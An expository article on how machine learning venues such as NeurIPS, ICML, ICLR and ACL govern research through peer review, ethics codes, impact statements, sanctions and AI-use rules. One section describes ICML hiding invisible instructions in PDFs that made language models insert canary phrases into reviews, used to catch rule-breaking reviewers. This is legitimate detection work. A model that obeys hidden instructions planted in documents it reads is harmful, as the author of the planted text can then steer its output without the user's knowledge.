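# How machine learning conferences and journals govern AI research

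## How conferences and journals came to make rules about harmful research

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data, and most of today's artificial intelligence is based on it. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, whereas researchers in many other sciences publish mainly in journals. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS, whose name is short for Neural Information Processing Systems, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR, which stands for International Conference on Learning Representations. They choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers read the submissions and advise on which to accept. Since 2020, conferences have also used peer review to ask authors what harm their work might do, and have claimed the right to reject or withdraw papers on ethical grounds.

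The journals *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the *Annals of Statistics* review papers all year round. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 of their papers for presentation at the NeurIPS conference in December. The word "venue" covers both conferences and journals.

A venue's influence over its authors comes almost entirely from their wish to be accepted. Acceptance at a leading venue is a credential for both institutions and individuals. In December 2026 the Munich Center for Machine Learning, a German research centre, advertised that it had 110 papers at NeurIPS, 94 in the main conference and 16 in workshops (MCML, 2026). The stakes are higher for individuals. According to BSSw's *accepting high quality software contributions as scientific publications*, an essay about high-performance computing,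 academic survival in that field generally requires papers in high-ranked journals or at top conferences, preferably many of them, "as in any other research field". The essay is an insider's account from a neighbouring discipline and doesn't measure how much a NeurIPS paper helps a job applicant.

### One paper's route to publication

The main text of a paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 may fill up to nine pages and must not reveal who wrote it, because authors and reviewers stay anonymous to each other. Authors also attach a checklist of questions on reproducibility, ethics and social impact. NeurIPS (2026) warns in its *Main Track Handbook* that organisers may desk-reject a paper, meaning reject it without considering its merits, if it breaks the format or anonymity rules.

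The paper is often already public by then. Authors may post a preprint, a version released without waiting for peer review, usually on the repository arXiv. NeurIPS allows preprints and tells reviewers not to look for them, though it may treat aggressive advertising of a paper under review as a violation.

Reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, and organisers assign them. The main review period for NeurIPS 2026 ran from May 29 to June 25, according to the reviewing guidelines for its Evaluations and Datasets track, which keeps the same dates as the main conference (NeurIPS, 2026). Each reviewer writes an assessment, grades the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. Each paper normally gets at least three reviews. A reviewer with a serious ethical concern can also attach an ethics flag to request a second review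 by people with expertise in ethics, law, privacy or a related field.

An area chair, a senior reviewer in charge of a group of papers, follows up on late reviews and asks reviewers to improve thin ones. The area chair then writes a meta-review telling the authors which points could change the outcome. The authors can reply in writing, with up to 10,000 characters per review, but may not upload a revised paper. Reviewers and the area chair read the replies, can question the authors further, and then continue the discussion privately. The area chair recommends a decision. A senior area chair, who supervises about ten area chairs, checks that they apply similar standards, and the program chairs, the researchers who run reviewing for that year, make the final decisions. An area chair may go against unanimous reviewers, but NeurIPS expects a justification as thorough as a full review.

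If NeurIPS accepts a paper, the authors revise it for publication, and NeurIPS posts the reviews and the discussion with the authors. Someone must then present the work in person, which in 2026 means travelling to Sydney, Atlanta or Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). If NeurIPS rejects the paper, the preprint stays online and the authors can submit to another conference.

### Power without law

People say that venues exercise "de facto governance" over AI research, meaning that they have control in practice though no law gives them any. A conference can refuse recognition, attach conditions to it, exclude people, and take recognition back, but it cannot forbid an experiment, fine a laboratory, or take a preprint off the internet.

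In 2026, ICLR's organisers desk-rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications, a common by-product of writing with AI language models. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) explains that software flagged suspect references, at least three people checked each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. The organisers had based their language-model rules on ICLR's code of ethics and treated breaches of the rules as breaches of the code. After an attacker leaked the identities of authors and reviewers, they also banned members of the research community who colluded or who threatened or harassed others.

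With conditional acceptance, a milder tool, a paper gets in only once its authors make specified changes. The 2021 NeurIPS program chairs used it for two papers whose reviewers could not agree whether a flaw was fatal, and both were eventually published. NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate ethical violations even after the conference and to revoke a paper's publication status. It may notify other conferences and the offenders' employers.

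Nearly all of the enforcement just described concerned misconduct in writing or reviewing papers. Using the same powers to make researchers think about harm to the outside world went further and required a separate argument.

### The 2018 proposal

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) argued in *It's Time to Do Something* that computing researchers advertised the social benefits of their work and left out the harms. The twelve authors had first published the text in March 2018 as a blog post for the Future of Computing Academy, a new group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. They compared computing research to a medical literature that reported what treatments cure and never mentioned side effects. They wrote that researchers praised the realism of generated video without discussing political deception, or the savings from automation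 without discussing the people who held the jobs.

They proposed that reviewers use their existing gatekeeping power to require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support any claim of harm with earlier research or reputable journalism, perhaps in a section near the end of the paper. The proposal's first, author-friendly test of "reasonable" was whether a relevant harm had received significant media coverage. If it had, authors should address it. Individual reviewers in many fields could start with the next paper they reviewed.

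The proposal predicted that this would expose some research that does more harm than good. It asked the researchers to first describe the technology or policy that might make the benefits outweigh the harm. If even that failed, the proposal said, grant reviewers should be very critical, because taxpayers should not have to fund work that hurts them. Conferences should still publish the papers, but the research community should consider a person's choice of projects in hiring, tenure and promotion, much as it already did with plagiarism.

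Hecht and colleagues were therefore proposing a disclosure rule, under which a harmful paper could be published only if it was open about the harm. One of their examples is a hypothetical study that predicts illness from people's behaviour on social media. Reviewers would reject it for misrepresenting its impact if it promised earlier diagnosis but ignored how tracking large numbers of people affects their privacy.

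They anticipated four objections. The most serious was that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology. They replied that researchers already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, so uncertainty is no excuse for leaving out harms, and that many harms are foreseeable anyway (the threat that driverless vehicles pose to jobs had been obvious for years). This is a good reply to an author who promises to transform healthcare, but a weaker one to an author who presents a mathematical proof and promises no such benefit. They answered the second objection, that authors and reviewers would disagree about what counts as harm, by saying that in many cases the rule only required a list of impacts. They admitted that some papers would suffer unfairly while standards settled, but thought this a small drawback. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, which they discouraged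 but preferred to no statement at all.

The post argued for the change and presented its main claim, that the change would push researchers to think harder about harm, as a hypothesis. Two years later, NeurIPS ran something close to a test of it.

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. A year later it introduced the paper checklist, which covered social impact along with reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. That year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), describe the checklist in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Outside the field, a 2022 report by the US National Academies, cited by the Computing Community Consortium (2024), also called for publication review to consider ethical and societal implications. NeurIPS added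 a code of ethics in 2023, and its *2026 Conference* page (2026) still links to that version. Under the 2026 rules, authors must complete the checklist but need not write a separate impact section. Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers but cannot reject them. In extreme cases, the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

### Scale and chance

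These duties fell on a system that was already short of experienced people. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, of which it accepted 5,290, just under a quarter, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Handling the 2025 submissions took 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. Each area chair had about 13 papers, the same as in 2021, when there were 708 area chairs for 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS kept the ratio steady by recruiting newcomers. The program chairs reported that more of their area chairs had nominated themselves and were doing the job for the first time, and that even experienced reviewers struggled with subjects for which an expert community was still forming. When authors asked for a chance to answer objections that area chairs had raised late, the program chairs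 replied that doing this fairly would add weeks and derail the conference.

NeurIPS has resorted to penalties to get reviewers to do their work. In 2025 it reversed 11 decisions because a co-author of each paper had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

Other conferences are under similar or worse strain. ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026 and accepted 5,355 (27.4%). At ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for conferences on language technology, submissions rose from 10,518 in the January 2026 cycle to 17,087 in May, while the number of reviewers rose by less than a quarter and the number of qualified area chairs went from 1,415 to 1,424. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gave these figures as the reason for requiring authors to do more reviewing. For AAAI 2027, another large AI conference, *高分拒，低分录？* (张, 2026) reported a third-party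 count of 42,024 submissions and an acceptance rate of 13.19%. It also reported cases in which a paper with an average reviewer score of 4.8 was accepted and one with an average of 6.8 was rejected.

NeurIPS has twice measured how much luck affects whether a paper is accepted. In the larger experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues randomly chose 10% of the 2021 submissions, duplicated them, and gave the two copies to separate committees of reviewers and chairs who did not know about the duplication. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under consideration. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of them, or 23%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the actual average rate of 22.7%, would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773).

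In the same data, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, so running the process again would change about half the list of accepted papers. The overall disagreement rate is lower because 580 of the 882 submissions were rejected by both committees or withdrawn. Some of the disagreements were over close calls, and the overall rate falls to 16% if decisions that an area chair had marked as ones that could go the other way are counted as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

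The earlier experiment, in 2014, had much the same result: the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the first had accepted. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, so growth alone did not visibly make decisions more arbitrary, although the 2014 sample of 166 papers was too small to rule out a modest change. The comparison also does not cover the doubling of submissions since 2021, which worried the 2025 chairs.

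Accepting fewer papers would not have made the committees' decisions more consistent. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if the 2021 area chairs had rejected every accepted paper they considered marginal, cutting the acceptance rate to 16%, the share of accepted papers that the other committee would have rejected would have risen to 63%. AAAI's acceptance rate is lower still, which might suggest similar inconsistency, but its reviewing differs, so the comparison is loose. Part of the problem may be that research is hard to rank by merit. In a survey that year, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

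Beygelzimer and colleagues sensibly concluded that authors should not let a rejection discourage them too much. But a researcher who expects half of all acceptances to depend on which reviewers are assigned has good reason to send a rejected paper to the next venue unchanged, which weakens rejection as a sanction. Rules about harm also depend on reviewers to notice problems, and in the 2021 experiment the two committees agreed even less about which papers needed an ethics review than about which to accept.

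## Writing a code of ethics that a conference can enforce

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics appears in full in the 2026 handbook, and its clauses vary widely in force. Two are outright bans. NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity.

Other clauses govern how authors work. Authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate, respect the licences of the datasets they use and, if they experiment on people, follow their institution's review procedure. Some clauses use "should" instead of "must". Authors should get people's consent before putting their data into a new dataset, or explain why they could not. They should also stop using deprecated datasets, which their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them.

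NeurIPS "strongly discourages" work that someone could use to deny people rights such as privacy, free speech or liberty. For most other harms, it asks authors only to consider the consequences and report those they know of or expect. They should consider whether their technology could injure people, help someone discriminate against them or open security holes, and whether it will damage the environment.

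Even the grounds for refusal leave authors a lot of room. A method for recognising vehicles in aerial photographs might make a missile more accurate, but its authors can truthfully name another primary goal. The ban on facilitating illegal activity depends on whose law applies, which NeurIPS leaves open. It tells researchers to check regional legal requirements, but it also allows for authors who could not comply with a law because of human rights violations, and asks them for additional information. The discouraged category, by contrast, covers too much. Almost any advance in face recognition or language processing could help a government restrict privacy or speech, so a conference that refused everything in that category would reject much of the research in its own field.

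A breach of any clause can bring the same penalties, with no scale to match them to the breach. NeurIPS may revoke publication, notify other conferences and the offenders' institutions, remove offenders from the reviewing system, and impose sanctions at future conferences. In *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), the NeurIPS organisers also proposed sharing data with "sister organizations" to help stop favouritism in reviewing. In May 2026, a separate web page with the code had nearly the same clauses but no list of penalties. On that page NeurIPS claimed only the right to reject the presentation of work that violates the code, so an author who had read only that page might fairly object to a revocation.

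At NeurIPS, the program chairs decide cases that arise during reviewing. If they suspect plagiarism, or collusion between authors and reviewers, the accused can reply before the chairs make a final decision. NeurIPS describes no such procedure for a breach of the code of ethics discovered after publication. It gives a hotline address, but doesn't say who would investigate or whether a decision could be appealed.

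### How other venues' codes differ

ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, drafted its code of ethics in February 2026 and took much of its inspiration from ICLR's. ICLR had written general principles for individual researchers and for the organisations that carry out, fund or host research. ECML PKDD's code likewise covers its sponsors.

The European code is stricter than the American one on experiments. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) requires authors to have approval from an ethics review board whenever they experiment on humans or animals. Most of the other duties are very broad. Participants should "avoid harm", be fair, and give more attention to less advantaged groups when interests conflict. The code has no clause on weapons. Each year's organisers may reject a paper at any point for violating the code, but only with the agreement of the conference's Steering Committee.

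ICML was less strict about weapons than NeurIPS. In 2024 it said that papers directly connected to human rights issues, such as weapons, should discuss the risks thoughtfully and recommend reasonable ways to reduce them. A paper on making a weapon deadlier could in principle meet that standard, but NeurIPS would reject it however thoughtful the discussion.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, adopted the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of writing its own, and told readers to replace ACM's name with ACL's. Under that code, a violation is inconsistent with membership of the society, so the sanction falls on a person as well as on a paper. ACL also has a separate policy on publication ethics that covers all its conferences, workshops and journals. A standing committee enforces this policy,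 following the procedures in *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024). Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka have co-chaired the committee since 2024, so they can remember how they handled previous cases. A conference with new program chairs every year may lack that continuity.

### Who gives a conference the right to set standards

A volunteer committee organises NeurIPS each year. Nobody outside the field elected its members, and they judge authors who live under many different laws.

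Experiments on people are a difficult case because researchers don't all have access to the same ethical review. In some countries, universities and hospitals have institutional review boards, committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Elsewhere, a researcher may have no such board. Requiring board approval would exclude careful researchers who cannot get it, but without that requirement a conference may accept experiments that nobody independent has examined. As a compromise, NeurIPS requires authors to use their institution's formal process if there is one, and otherwise lets them use an equivalent informal one, such as a review by their peers. This keeps the conference open to more people, but colleagues are a weaker check than a board with the power to stop a study.

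The best argument for letting a research community set its own standards is that national law is a poor substitute. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers should not rely on regional or national laws, because the authors may come from somewhere else. They should judge by the ACL code and remember that ideas of ethical behaviour vary across cultures and over time. Without a common code, the outcome of a paper's ethics review could depend on where the reviewer lived. A community can also claim that its members consented, to some degree, to rules it made itself. ACL volunteers wrote the publication ethics policy, and the society voted to adopt it. The volunteers hoped it would be uncontroversial because it mostly recorded what people already did.

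But consent means less when careers depend on publishing at a handful of conferences, and a few institutions in a few countries may end up setting the standards for everyone. The three ethics review chairs of NeurIPS 2026 work at Microsoft Research, at Princeton, and at both Intel Labs and the University of Virginia (NeurIPS, 2026). The wider committee is more international, with members at Peking University and National Taiwan University. Many NeurIPS authors work in China. In 2025, China overtook the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an AI World analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). ACL wrote its own rules, but the same objection applies because they are based on a code of ethics from a computing society in New York.

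### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook stating that its foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) describes this as the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The handbook linked to a US government search tool that covered many more institutions than the law required NeurIPS to exclude, including the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier restrictions had applied only to those on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

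The China Computer Federation responded on March 25 by accusing NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and urging Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to the conference or reviewing for it. Guangming Daily (2026) reported that the federation would drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the conference did not correct its mistake. Researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, publicly refused to review for NeurIPS, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

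On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funds to attend NeurIPS 2026. Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), applicants for its project grants could no longer list that year's NeurIPS papers among their representative achievements. The papers' academic influence could still be recognised if Chinese scholarly societies had evaluated them. A much harsher commentary that CAST published the same day described a conference "tainted by political sycophancy", as quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

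NeurIPS reversed the policy hours later. NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, wrote that it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations, and apologised. Under the final wording, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference cannot accept or publish submissions from Specially Designated Nationals, or from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It will consider submissions from everyone else. (The corrected page still places the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which keeps the list, in the State Department. It belongs to the Treasury.)

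In April, The Wire China reported that CAST had kept its position despite the apology. A Chinese scientist and former NeurIPS area chair said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Chinese scientific bodies had begun asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, who sits on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on Chinese social media: "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

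This was a mistake about the law, and NeurIPS fixed it in four days. Still, the researchers running the conference had not chosen the rule, and wrote that they were saddened to learn of it. They also cannot change the part of the rule that remains while the foundation operates under US jurisdiction. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have disclosed whether they had asked the US government for exemptions. Others suggested moving the foundation abroad. Governments have occasionally given way in such disputes, as in 2004, when the US sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo.

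In this dispute, individual reviewers, the federation and CAST all objected within the same few days, so nobody can say whose pressure mattered most. But a venue's influence depends on funders and employers counting its papers as achievements, and CAST could stop counting them.

### What venues punish when they can detect it

In 2026, conferences rejected hundreds of papers for breaches of their rules on AI use. These rules are far easier to enforce than a duty to consider harm, because a breach often leaves traces in the text.

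A nonexistent reference is the easiest breach to prove, since anyone can look it up. At least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 contained one or more, according to an independent analysis cited by Jessica (2026) in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog. She asked whether a conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. ACL 2026 rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, regardless of whether a person or a language model had made up the references. Software flagged suspect references in the final checks before publication, and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works did not exist.

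It is harder to prove that AI wrote a paper's prose. NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. In 2026 its authors could use AI for research, copy-editing and similar changes, but had to write the text themselves. On June 2 the track's chairs announced in a blog post (NeurIPS, 2026) that they were rejecting 178 of 969 submissions, or 18.4%. They asked authors to show that another 123 submissions had followed the rule.

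The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. It divides a paper into windows and flags each one that it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. With the usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. A few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a long window, so the chairs reran the test with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

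They then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Authors could appeal |

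To appeal, authors had to supply a version history from before and after the AI edits and show that the AI had added no new substance.

The chairs had good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes untouched human writing for AI. Audits put its false-positive rate below 0.1%, and none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT existed, scored 50% or more. They had less evidence on human writing that an AI had edited within the rules, because they tested such edits on only ten short passages. Pangram flagged none of them, but a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of passages with any one kind of edit would still clear all ten about one time in ten. The chairs acted on the score alone only when most of a paper's windows were flagged, which gave authors some further protection. Pangram also missed some AI text. Only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored 90% or more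 with the shorter windows.

Even a perfect detector would not have solved the problem, because the chairs were worried about authors who let AI do their thinking or did not check its output. NeurIPS conceded that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who use it irresponsibly. It put the burden of proof on the authors, arguing that the research community should not have to tell the two apart.

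ICML tried to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models, using a method that makes false accusations very unlikely. Each reviewer in the main track worked under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for judging the work. Everyone under the ban had asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

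ICML's program chairs added text to submitted PDFs, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, and people checked every match. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000. The method caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, organisers may reject every submission by an author who breaks the AI policy as a reviewer, regardless of merit. Co-authors can therefore have a paper rejected because of a review they had no part in.

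The trap caught 506 reviewers, under 5% of those assigned to the ban, and missed far more. Most models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time in tests, but reviewers could remove the instructions or rewrite the output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), Kim, Deng and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers and chairs in July, after reviewing had ended. Of the 732 respondents who had reviewed under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model, even though the survey excluded everyone ICML had caught. Of those who had reviewed under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as having a model draft part of the review. Respondents were a small group and probably more conscientious than reviewers as a whole, so the true rates may be higher.

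The ban doesn't seem to have changed which papers were accepted. With the organisers' help, Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random 10% of them to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest. They also randomly assigned willing reviewers to one policy or the other and compared scores on 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. The average difference was 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

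Estimating the effect of AI use from this result requires knowing how much the ban reduced that use. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a language model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If the gap in the experiment was that large, AI use raised scores by at most about a tenth of a point on average. But when the researchers ran Pangram on reviews from the second experiment, it classed 48.2% of those written under the ban as human-written, against 35.4% of those written under the permissive policy. With a gap of only 13 points, an effect of half a point would still fit the data.

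Among the reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use, many blamed their workload or said they were unsure which uses were acceptable. Several respondents praised the hidden instructions but considered them "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models could get around them. Others wanted conferences to supply a vetted language model that logs how reviewers use it. NeurIPS is exploring a tool of its own in 2026, though Kim and colleagues point out that providing one would not stop reviewers from using something else.

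## Asking authors to state the consequences of their work

Conference organisers can learn whether authors have thought about harm only by asking them. NeurIPS began asking every author in 2020. The answers have varied with the wording of the question, where it appears and whether authors must answer it.

### Designing the question

Organisers have to decide whether discussing consequences is required or optional, and whether authors do it in a separate section or on a form. They can ask about harms alone or about benefits too. They also decide whether the discussion counts towards the paper's page limit and whether reviewers should judge it.

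In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to discuss "the broader impact of their work, including possible societal consequences", both good and bad, in a separate section that did not count towards the page limit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. Authors could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical. Reviewers had to check that authors had addressed the impact adequately, but NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

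The next year's program chairs dropped the separate section. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted both more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impact. The new checklist asked, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" (not applicable) without giving a reason. The chairs planned to tell reviewers that "no" was sometimes fine and that authors who were open about harm deserved credit. Any discussion of impact now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, encouraging authors to use the room for societal impact. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, pointed out that authors could fill the extra page with something else.

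NeurIPS has reworded the question since. Jessica Hullman's 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, quotes the 2023 version, which began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". In 2026 NeurIPS is asking about benefits again, and authors must say whether their paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts", according to the checklist attached to *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026). Those who answer "no" or "n/a" should explain why. NeurIPS accepts that much research is foundational and has no particular application, but it wants authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application, such as disinformation or surveillance. It desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist, according to a copy of its *paper information checklist*.

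ICML still requires a separate section on a paper's consequences, outside the page limit. Its 2026 call for papers supplied two sentences that authors may copy word for word if those consequences are the well-established ones of advancing the field. In the first, they state that the paper's goal is to advance machine learning. In the second, they acknowledge "many potential societal consequences of our work" but say they feel none "must be specifically highlighted here." ICML warns authors that anyone who later reviews the paper's ethics will see what they wrote.

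The ready-made text fits fewer papers than authors might think. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly tied to their method, data or application, but can leave out speculative ones. They should also use the impact statement to address any copyrighted material in their datasets. Large collections of text and images scraped from the web usually contain some, so authors who train on them would break this rule if they used only the two ready-made sentences.

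| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must supply | Separate section | Checklist answer | Checklist answer | Separate section |
| Subject | Benefits and harms | Harms | Benefits and harms | Broader impact, including ethics |
| Does the discussion use up the page limit? | No | Yes | Yes, unless it is in an appendix | No |
| Least an author can write | "Not applicable", for theoretical work | "No" or "n/a" | "No" or "n/a", with a reason | The two ready-made sentences |

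In language technology, ACL Rolling Review asks authors to complete its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Authors must also discuss their work's positive or negative impacts in the paper itself.

On the 2026 review form, NeurIPS reviewers state whether the authors have adequately addressed the "limitations and implications" of their work. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection, but that they should treat a failure to discuss dual use, the possibility that legitimate research could also be used to do serious harm, as a clear ethics concern. Reviewers may then ask for a revision or recommend rejection. Under these instructions, it is safer for authors to mention a harm than to leave it out, but only if reviewers read the discussion, and many authors have doubted that they do.

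### Arguments for and against a requirement

Prunkl and colleagues gave four reasons to require impact statements. The people who build a method often know best what it can do and where it breaks down, so they may foresee a use or a failure before regulators do. Once they have written it down, others can look for a technical fix or prepare a law. Writing the statement may also make authors reflect and, over the years, choose different projects. Finally, a large set of statements shows which risks the field agrees on and which it disputes.

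They also listed six ways in which the requirement could go wrong:

- Statements might be vague, biased or speculative.
- A short statement might trivialise ethics by suggesting that anyone can foresee all the consequences of their research in a paragraph.
- Researchers might resent the chore and, with it, responsible research in general.
- Readers might feel falsely secure about work whose authors had played down the risks.
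- The conference might unintentionally signal that ethics is a box to tick at the end, or that individual engineers are the best judges of their own work.
- The research community might split along political or institutional lines.

Much of their evidence came from other fields, and some of it was discouraging. In a British pilot, nanoscience researchers who applied for grants had to list any environmental, health or societal risks of their projects. Most wrote about fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety. Very few discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

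NeurIPS also asks authors about consequences after the work is finished, whereas a funder or an institutional review board reviews the plan and can insist on changes. Authors who discover a serious problem while writing their statement may have already posted a preprint. They can describe the problem, hold back some code or data, or make different choices in later research.

Prunkl and colleagues expected authors to emphasise the benefits of their work, since researchers routinely do. They thought company researchers might be under particular pressure to do so, because an employer may want to protect its business or avoid legal liability.

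### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to see whether the authors had declined to write one. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opt-outs. That count includes 45 of 74 ambiguous statements. Counting none of the 74 would give 7%, and counting all of them 11%.

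The opt-out rate varied far more by subject. Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, compared with 2% of applied papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The theorists who opted out were following the rules, since NeurIPS had told them that they could write "not applicable".

Most statements were about a paragraph long. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138, close to the 191-word example that NeurIPS had provided. The shortest consisted only of "Not applicable". The longest was 4,337 words, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing ethical questions. Even without it, statements in papers on language processing averaged 223 words, against 166 in papers on computer vision, which includes face recognition. Statements averaged 182 words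 in papers by authors based only in the United States and 135 in papers from China, perhaps partly because NeurIPS papers must be in English.

A statement's length is weak evidence of thought, because 61 words of padding would count as engagement. To see what authors were writing about, Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", which appeared an average of 4.6 and 3.6 times per statement, respectively. They called this a crude proxy, since an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, even without using a synonym of "positive".

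In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted a sample of 300 statements from the same year by theme. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment came up in 10%, as did interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how a model works. Only 6% mentioned labour, although Hecht and colleagues had used jobs lost to automation as an example of a harm that researchers overlook. This may be partly because few papers bear directly on anyone's job. Some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any.

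Authors also had different ideas of what NeurIPS wanted. Some discussed only effects on their technical field, some discussed only immediate effects, and others discussed reproducibility. Ashurst and colleagues suspected that some had confused the section with the "broader impacts" part of a grant application, where funders mostly want to hear about benefits.

The 2020 statements gave some support to two of the hopes Prunkl and colleagues had described. Some authors had clearly reflected on their work, and the statements together showed which risks the field widely recognised. But many statements had little substance, as Prunkl and colleagues had feared.

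### Little time and little reason to spend more

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked 50 researchers how they had approached stating the broader impact of their work. They recruited respondents through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, and 37 of the 50 had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. The survey's percentages are only rough because the sample was small and consisted entirely of volunteers.

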